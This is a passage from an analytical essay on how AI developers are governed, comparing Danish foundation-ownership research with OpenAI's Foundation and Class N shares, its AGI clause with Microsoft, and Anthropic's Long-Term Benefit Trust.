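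Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge that founders are more likely to give a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They argue that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can foresee profits so far ahead. This makes foresight an unlikely explanation, but strengths the company already had, such as its culture or market position, could also last for decades. Several foundations that own companies, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, funded the research.

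One explanation for the difference from dual-class founders is that foundation directors have little chance to enrich themselves. In Denmark they receive fixed pay, about $13,000 a year on average in one sample, and no share options. A foundation can't distribute profits to the people who run it, and it must send a regulator audited accounts that disclose dealings with its directors. Power may therefore be less dangerous when the people who hold it have little chance to profit from it. This suggests less risk of abuse by the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board, since they do so through a share that carries no claim on profits. But they also lose no money if they do nothing, so they may have less incentive to work hard.

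### The distance between two boards

Some foundations are much more separate from their companies than others, which matters for labs. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and just announce which one they are speaking for. At the other, the foundation has its own directors, staff and offices. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) call this separation "managerial distance" and measure it for 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008.

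They gave each foundation one point for each of six features:

- no more than two of its directors sit on the company's board
- other investors own part of the company
- the company's shares trade on the stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- its office has a different address from the company's
- its charter states a general charitable purpose

Each extra point went with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given that the average return was about 5 percent. The overlap between the boards mattered most. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.6 percent, and those that shared more earned 3.8 percent. Some overlap was still better than none. Profits were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. A foundation presumably needs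 somebody who knows what is going on in the company, but if too many of its directors sit on both boards, its board ends up judging its own decisions.

Most OpenAI Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so OpenAI would not score a point for the first feature. About 60 percent of the Danish companies in the sample also had a majority of overlapping directors.

Distance also affected whether companies replaced their chief executives after poor results, which bears more directly on accountability. Each extra point of distance nearly doubled the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year, and greater distance strengthened the link between low profits and replacement. With no distance, poor results had no significant effect on whether the chief executive was replaced. However, the data don't separate dismissals from voluntary departures. Another study by Thomsen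 found that Danish foundation-owned companies generally replace managers less often than other companies do, though they also survive longer.

Profitable companies might find it easier to attract outside investors and afford a separate office. To test whether profits came first, Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed the 1998 scores of 84 companies. Distance in 1998 predicted profits five to ten years later, but profits in 1998 didn't predict later distance, which suggests that distance came first. Foundation directors also told them that many of the arrangements had arisen by accident. If so, the arrangements are slightly like a random experiment, though founders who ran their companies well may also have chosen directors more carefully.

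When Hansmann and Thomsen left out every company with outside investors, the effect of separate boards became small and could easily have been chance. Separate boards may work only when there are also other shareholders who complain. But in Schröder and Thomsen's data, unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones. It is not yet clear whether outside investors make a foundation more attentive or distract it.

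Until 2011, Danish law required more than half the directors of a foundation that owned a bank to sit on the bank's board. Some of these banks took excessive risks and failed in the financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not supervising them. Parliament abolished the requirement after the failures and after seeing early results of Hansmann and Thomsen's research. The case suggests that shared directors can weaken an owner's supervision, but it wasn't a controlled test.

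### From returns to safety

Almost all of these studies measure profits, share prices or valuations. A lab that skips a safety test saves money, and if any resulting harm falls on strangers who never sue, its return on assets goes up. So a structure that helps a foundation's directors protect profits might not help them protect safety, and could even make them worse at it.

Which of these is more likely depends on why distance works. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the company's managers find it harder to win over separate directors. If so, distance should help with any goal, because a board that can resist managers who want to waste money can also resist those who want to rush a release. But they also suggest that separate directors begin to think like the company's founder or owner and concentrate on its performance. A foundation that funds its charitable work from the company's profits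 may then behave like any other investor. Hansmann and Thomsen's data can't distinguish the two explanations. A lab that separated its boards would be wise to also give the foundation its own safety information, so that the foundation's directors don't have to rely on the share price alone.

Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct and governance provide the nearest thing to a non-financial test. Thomsen argues in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership can improve a company's record on sustainability, and a separate study by Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better environmentally and socially. This counts against the fear that foundations care only about money. But such ratings combine many things, from carbon emissions to the makeup of the board, and a company can score well while selling a dangerous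 product. Data on product recalls, fatal accidents at work or fines for pollution would be better evidence, and researchers could collect it for the companies these studies already cover.

### Labs with one dominant shareholder

Two of the largest AI developers have a single dominant shareholder. DropThe estimates that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 60 percent of the company's votes. Elon Musk dominates SpaceX, which took over his AI lab xAI in February 2026. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) noted that SpaceX was publicly traded by July.

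If Meta released a model that did serious damage, Zuckerberg couldn't plausibly say that another body had final authority over the release. Bovens's method of making the chief executive answer for everybody would work well, since he could have stopped it.

Inside the company, though, people could do little with this clarity. Meta's directors can question Zuckerberg, vote against him in a board meeting or resign in protest, but he can outvote all other shareholders when their seats come up for election. Their influence therefore depends on whether he wants to hear objections. Other dual-class companies often lack even a formal check on the controlling shareholder. ISS found that 52 percent of dual-class companies with a controlling shareholder had neither an independent chair nor an independent lead director, compared with 12 percent of companies with equal voting rights per share and no controlling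 shareholder.

Even when formal authority is clear, it can also be unclear who really decides. Musk runs several companies, so, like the overstretched principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, he may well approve things he hasn't examined. An investigator would know at once that Musk had the right to stop a release, but might still have to find out whether he knew about it and who had advised him.

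That leaves forums outside the company, such as courts, regulators, customers and employees. They know whom to question, but the wedge between the controller's voting power and shareholding weakens fines, one of their main penalties. If a regulator fined a company $10 billion, a controller with 15 percent of the shares would bear $1.5 billion of it. The other $8.5 billion would fall on shareholders who couldn't have prevented the offence and couldn't remove him afterwards. To deter him as much as it would a sole owner, the regulator would have to make the fine almost seven times as large or penalise him personally.

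## What OpenAI's governing documents settle and leave open

OpenAI has no dominant shareholder of this kind. The nonprofit at the top of its structure has controlled the business since 2019 through charters, contracts and agreements with regulators, only some of which are public. These documents state exactly who appoints the company's directors but are much less clear about which company decisions the nonprofit can block for safety reasons.

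### The structure from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary as a limited liability company, which let the owners largely write their own rules in an operating agreement. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit's control as "management-level", which made its board responsible for the entire business. The operating agreement also changed the duties of the people who ran the subsidiary, whose primary duty, according to Not For Private Gain, was to advance the charitable mission.

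OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that they could lose their money, and that they would be wise to think of an investment as a donation. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that Microsoft nonetheless invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, with profits capped at 100 times its initial investment and no seat on the nonprofit's board.

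The ranking of mission over profit was therefore public and clear. If the company had put revenue ahead of safety, a forum could have questioned one board, using a written order of priorities as the standard. In practice the board had less power than this suggests. It dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

OpenAI was less transparent about the money. It never disclosed the details of the profit caps, so outsiders couldn't work out how much the nonprofit stood to receive. If the company had eventually made $500 billion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $400 billion under caps totaling $100 billion, but only $100 billion under caps totaling $400 billion.

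### How the 2025 terms came about

By late 2024 OpenAI needed more money than investors would provide under these terms. Ebrahim reports that the money from a $6.6 billion funding round would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional for-profit business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation should run the business, while the nonprofit funded charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept no more power than any other minority shareholder.

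The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the authority to object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review of more than a year, for which the office hired independent lawyers and an investment bank. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. In a letter that month, it assured California's attorney general that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so (OpenAI, 2025).

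Three documents from late October 2025 set out OpenAI's new structure: a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit, a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general with similar conditions, and the new company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions by OpenAI in the agreements with the two states.

OpenAI says its new structure lets it raise capital and keep talented staff while maintaining "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It also says that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit business, and still does.

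Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks nobody would have designed OpenAI's structure this way. "OpenAI didn't choose its arrangement except for the initial nonprofit structure," he told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Starting as a nonprofit limited how OpenAI could later raise money, and Fried considers the result the best it could do under those constraints.

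This convincingly explains why a charity controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It explains the details of the 2025 agreements less well. Experienced lawyers on both sides had many months to work those out, so history alone can't account for any important term that lacks a public definition.

### The exact terms

The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the shares.

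The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares with a vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

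Shareholders other than the Foundation can't appoint directors, but they can help remove them. Under the certificate, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the equity, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If every share had one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken 90 percent of the other shares, so the employees and other investors would have needed Microsoft's support.

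The Foundation would then appoint the replacement, so hostile shareholders could dismiss three of the company's nine directors a year and still not install anyone they preferred. The right to remove directors is therefore mostly a way to punish one, perhaps for pressing too hard for a delay. A director who wanted to keep the seat might take that into account.

Regulators have a more limited role. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count as filed unless it includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense.

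But the notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto. If the Foundation filed a complete notice on 1 March, it could give its consent on 22 March unless the attorney general persuaded it to wait or asked a court to intervene. The list also doesn't expressly mention giving up the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by listing it.

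The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders or any other interest. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance such interests. On all other matters, OpenAI's directors are allowed to put the mission ahead of profits but don't have to, as Fried and Reiter point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

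The agreements also define fairly exactly the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to stop a release. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can use its judgement to halt the release of a model or AI system even if the model has passed the company's risk thresholds.

### What counts as "safety and security"

Both the directors' special duty and the committee's right of approval apply to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. They clearly cover releasing a model that can help people make weapons. It is harder to say whether they cover a contract with the Pentagon, a cut in the testing budget, or a campaign against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and later asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

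The classification can determine the outcome. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost the company $1 billion in revenue and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. The directors could lawfully decide either way. If they treat the delay as a safety issue, they must ignore the shareholders' loss. If they treat it as a scheduling question, they may weigh that loss against the mission and decide that the delay is too expensive.

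California's memorandum sends disputes under it to a court in San Francisco, but it names nobody at OpenAI to settle doubtful cases as they come up. The wording of the directors' duty partly fills this gap, because it covers "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. If the committee decides to act on something, the company's directors must apparently treat it as a safety issue. But the committee's approval right extends only to actions "relating to safety and security", so the definition is somewhat circular. If the company disputed the committee's authority over a budget cut, it could argue that the committee had no right to take up the matter.

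A director who considers only the mission can still have reasons to care about money. She might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that humanity benefits if it does. The rule excludes the shareholders' interest in profit, but it probably doesn't exclude this argument. OpenAI itself describes its structure as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together. A forum would find it hard to prove whether this argument or the shareholders' interest had persuaded a director.

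Some critics see a bigger problem in the mission statement. Ebrahim noticed that it no longer included the word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, and he argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. Fried thinks the change matters little, because the agreements with the attorneys general require attention to safety anyway. Fried's argument is stronger. In April 2025, before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the purpose clause in the nonprofit's articles, which already promised only that AGI would benefit all of humanity. The directors' duty on safety issues is also more specific than the word "safely", though not specific enough to show which issues count as safety issues.

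### Documents that outsiders can't read

Several gaps in the public record concern documents that exist but haven't been published. Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give this contract, and any material amendment to it, to California's attorney general, but it hasn't published the contract. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

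The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. Outsiders know little about that practice either. The main source for it is a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024 to define the committee's powers. The consent is also unpublished, and the memorandum quotes only a phrase from it about overseeing safety processes. To find out whether the committee must approve a large training run, for example, an outsider would have to read a contract and a board resolution that are both secret.

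A second unpublished contract covers the resources that the company provides to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides.

This rule makes it clearer who is responsible for the committee's staffing. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors without their own staff can oversee a company with thousands of employees. If the committee lacks staff, its members can't put all the blame on the company, because the Foundation's board had the right to demand more help and the final say in any dispute about it.

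The Foundation's leaders may not see oversight as its main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its legal powers. Still, his description leaves out the body that can halt a release.

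The company's internal procedures don't resolve the uncertainty. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release, makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In September 2026 the framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and didn't reflect the two separate OpenAI entities or the committee's power, under the agreements, to stop a release. An engineer who relied on it could easily misunderstand who made the final decision. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

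OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of these documents confidential, such as contract passages that might describe security measures or commercially sensitive technology, but it could redact those parts and publish the rest. Not For Private Gain asked for the board's consent in November 2025 and again in September 2026, so OpenAI's continued silence is probably deliberate, though its motive is unknown.

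Some accountability is possible despite the secrecy. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract, and senior people from the Foundation and the company must be available to meet regularly with the attorney general's office. Employees, journalists, customers and legislators have much less information. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote when he joined the committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't apply that standard to the committee until they know what it is supposed to approve.

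### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. The Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board.

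OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. Delaware asked for two directors who don't serve on the company's board, which OpenAI now has. California's memorandum, however, refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter. Christiano qualifies if "current" meant on the board at the deadline, but not if it meant already on the board when the parties signed. The dispute hardly seems worth having, since the purpose was to separate the boards further, but it shows how ambiguity can get into a document by accident.

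According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, and he will recuse himself there from model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. By contrast, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial connections to OpenAI or its market. For example, Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

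Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. It may conclude that a director who runs one of the company's customers can still exercise independent judgement. Directors who serve on both the company's and the nonprofit's boards must attend annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the company's overseers what they owe the nonprofit.

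OpenAI's reason for the overlap, avoiding "fragmented governance", deserves some weight. Separate boards might give the company contradictory instructions, or each might assume that the other was watching. Shared directors also receive the company's information directly. On safety issues, their duties conflict less than they appear to, because directors must consider only the mission in both roles.

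The overlap is more harmful when the Foundation has to judge the company board's decisions. The nine shared directors form a majority of the body that can remove them, so if they approved a release that went badly, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of their votes to remove anyone. At OpenAI, 82 percent of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, compared with no more than a quarter at the Danish companies that did best in Hansmann and Thomsen's study. The Foundation could probably stay well informed with far fewer shared directors.

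Because of the overlap, the appointment right could also protect the company's leaders. Not For Private Gain points out that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, the main effect of their power is to make the company's board less dependent on large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. The Class N shares may have served both purposes. Either way, investors can't easily force a change of direction, and whether that is good for safety depends on the people the shares protect.

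### Twenty-six percent of the shares

The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint OpenAI's whole board whether it owns 26 percent of the equity or 5 percent. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's control was stronger, yet reports put its equity at only about 2 percent. Some commentators confuse ownership with the right to appoint directors, and infer from the Foundation's stake that it has lost most of its control. Ebrahim, for example, writes that with 26 percent of the shares, the nonprofit's board "has given up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company".

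The Foundation's percentage stake determines how much it gains when the company's value rises and how hard it is for other shareholders to remove a director. Issuing new shares reduces that percentage. Not For Private Gain estimated that it might have fallen to about 22 percent after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that level, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 86 percent of the other shares, instead of 90 percent.

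The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. But as OpenAI describes it, the reward depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years. A rushed release would therefore help the Foundation earn the reward only if it increased the company's value in the long run, and a disaster could wipe out the reward.

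Ebrahim's comparison of OpenAI with Health Net is more useful than his calculation. When Health Net, a Californian health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a foundation. A majority owner's votes come with its investment, but the OpenAI Foundation's appointment power comes from a special class of shares, the Class N shares, which its board could give up without selling any of its ordinary stake. The terms of the Class N shares therefore matter more than the size of the stake.

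A better objection is that the Foundation may not use its power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He is right to distinguish legal power from its use, but "ever" goes too far, given Altman's dismissal in 2023. Kolter has also since testified that his committee formally requested two delays.

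Fried and Reiter make almost the opposite criticism, that the Foundation's directors have too much power over investors and that the 2025 agreements did not tighten the constraints on them. Both criticisms could be right, because Weissman is concerned with real authority and Fried and Reiter with formal authority. The current directors, most of whom also run the company's board, may never overrule its management. Their successors would inherit the same legal powers and might use them very differently, which is why Fried wants people to judge the structure over decades.

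### After a share sale

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a public share sale, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and executives expected it to be a public company by 2027. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive the sale.

Nothing in California's memorandum ends these rights when the company goes public. It has no expiry date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Class N powers last as long as the Foundation keeps the shares. By default, then, the rights survive a public offering, and weakening them would require the Foundation's approval and notice to the attorney general.

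The main uncertainty is whether the Foundation would agree to weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because investors disliked the structure. Most of the people who would consider such a request on the Foundation's behalf also sit on the board of the company that wants to sell the shares. They would at least be easy to identify, since the documents make clear whose consent is necessary.

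The committee's contract is harder to assess. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days. It does for changes to the Class N rights. The public might not learn of a change until OpenAI described its controls in a prospectus. Prospective shareholders may therefore be the first outsiders to get a full account of those controls, because they could sue if it were misleading.

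### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained the best-known open term in the industry. The software developer Willison (2026) follows it in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* from the first deal in July 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, Microsoft's commercial rights would no longer apply to the new technology.

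The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is vague enough that experts could argue for decades about what counts as work, how autonomous a system has to be, and whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. But OpenAI was clear that the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had been reached. If the board had declared it too early or too late, everyone would have known whom to ask for an explanation.

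Each side could accept this in 2019. The nonprofit kept the possibility of withholding AGI from commercial use, and Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft got access to everything OpenAI built before AGI, and gave up little if it expected AGI to be decades away. A precise definition would have forced the two sides to discuss how soon the licence might end, and might have prevented the deal. The vagueness was also partly unavoidable, because nobody in 2019 knew how to write a good definition.

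As AGI began to seem closer, the open term gave OpenAI bargaining power, even without a declaration that AGI had been reached. Suppose Microsoft valued the rest of its licence at $50 billion and saw a 10 percent chance that OpenAI could declare AGI early and win the resulting dispute. The clause would then cost Microsoft $5 billion on average, and Microsoft would be willing to make concessions worth up to that amount to remove the risk.

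A later version gave Microsoft much more protection. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This replaced a philosophical question with a dollar figure, but people could still disagree about whether a system was able to earn profits it hadn't yet earned.

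The definition also had little to do with the Charter's. A system that could do almost any human job would not qualify if competition kept its price low, while a much less capable one might qualify if it sold enough advertising. The main effect was to postpone AGI, for the purposes of the contract, until Microsoft and the other early investors could receive their full returns. This also helped OpenAI, which gained a partner less worried about losing its licence and could still describe AGI in public as something reserved for humanity. The public couldn't compare the two definitions until the report appeared.

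In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer end Microsoft's rights by its own decision. In exchange, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel had not verified AGI by then. The nonprofit lost more than either company gained in clarity. Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's rights had previously excluded AGI, which left open the possibility of not commercialising it, and that they no longer did.

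In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged, but two months later they abandoned the clause. Under the agreement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), this was valuable because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal.

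| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit could withhold AGI; Microsoft got everything before it |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | Not disclosed | Microsoft and other early investors |
| October 2025 | An unpublished contractual definition | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Microsoft was safe from a one-sided declaration; OpenAI got a time limit |
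| April 2026 | Nothing depends on it | Nobody | Microsoft got certain payments; OpenAI could use other clouds |

The history of the clause is unusually good evidence of strategic ambiguity. The reported 2023 agreement shows that the parties could replace the vague term with a measurable one when it suited them, so at least from then on, the public vagueness was a choice. It also shows why renegotiation is risky for outsiders. The original clause protected people who were not parties to the contract, and the two companies gradually traded that protection for terms more useful to themselves. The attorneys general reviewed the 2025 restructuring and did not restore that protection.

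The OpenAI Foundation's mission still refers to AGI, but no profit figure or panel defines AGI there. The Foundation's directors have to interpret the term themselves when they decide whether the company is serving that mission.

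## What Anthropic's governing documents settle and leave open

Anthropic began as a business, unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and later acquired one. Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to guard the company's mission, which let them decide how much power to give it. The trust can elect most of the company's directors, but other people can change or overrule the trust, on terms that Anthropic kept largely private until October 2026. The documents make it fairly clear who would prevail at first in a dispute over a dangerous model, but the final outcome would depend on how the founders and employees voted.

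### How the trust works

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic created in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who explain the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, drafted it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but aren't neutral. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic reasoned that a young company often works best with few stakeholders and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

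The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose, whereas an ordinary trust serves beneficiaries, such as its founder's grandchildren. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected this duty, the trust agreement lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce it.

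The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now choose new ones by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. According to Morley and colleagues, trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Zinner adds that they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. The founders therefore hear about a new trustee in advance and can object, but they have no vote.

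Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company repeated when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July (Anthropic, 2026). This removes the most obvious financial motive but leaves others. Kahn (2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the executives who could offer it. A rule that made trustees wait two years before working for the company would mostly solve this.

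The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The Class T share also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

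A right to notice is much weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its share sale, denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who oppose a planned release can advise against it and replace the directors they elected, but they can't forbid it themselves.

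### A majority on paper

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. In 2024 AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust would be able to elect two of the five directors that July and three in November. Yet Anthropic didn't announce that trust-appointed directors were a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined a board that had grown to seven.

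The majority lasted about five weeks. On 22 May Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, stepped down. As the business ethics professor Kingston pointed out, this left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The seat was still empty in early October. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided an evenly split vote. The trust lost its majority without anyone having to amend a document or win a vote. The trustees plainly had the right to fill the seat, so they can't blame the loss on an unclear text.

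Outsiders also struggled to work out which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic announced that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, had joined the board but didn't say who appointed him, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Kingston first thought so too, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as the trust's choice. People can't judge the trustees by the directors they pick without knowing who those directors are, and Anthropic could have disclosed this in one sentence.

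Some observers doubt that the trustees have enough expertise in AI safety. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Bernanke; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the original trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston worried that the trust covered foreign policy and economics better than the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire experts to fill this gap, since they can ask the company for resources. Without expert help, they would probably have to rely on the company's account of a model's dangers.

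### Why stockholders can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe several ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating with directors they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

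The lawyers call this last possibility a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Because the trustees choose their own successors, they could otherwise become careless or pursue a private agenda with no one able to stop them. The required supermajority rises over time because the company will have more experience with the trust and will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful.

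Anthropic's explanation that the trust is an experiment would justify a narrower power. Stockholders could correct a design flaw, such as a missing procedure for a trustee who falls ill, without being able to reverse a decision about a particular model. A failsafe against the trustees, by contrast, is useful only if it works against their actual decisions. Neither account limits the override to design flaws, so stockholders could presumably use it because they disliked something the trust's directors had done.

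### The dispute over the thresholds

In 2024 AI Lab Watch feared that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the unpublished supermajority needed to overrule the trust, which could leave it powerless. Even unused, the threat could stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch couldn't think of a good reason to withhold the percentage, and concluded that the details would probably make Anthropic look bad.

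A commenter on the post suggested almost the opposite, that the details might be strong and Anthropic might be worried about alarming investors who remembered the crisis on OpenAI's board. Vagueness could plausibly reassure two audiences at once, since someone worried about safety can read "sufficiently large supermajorities" as 95 percent and a nervous investor can read it as 60 percent. However, the commenter also expected that major investors knew the real terms. If they did, the vagueness hid the terms only from the public.

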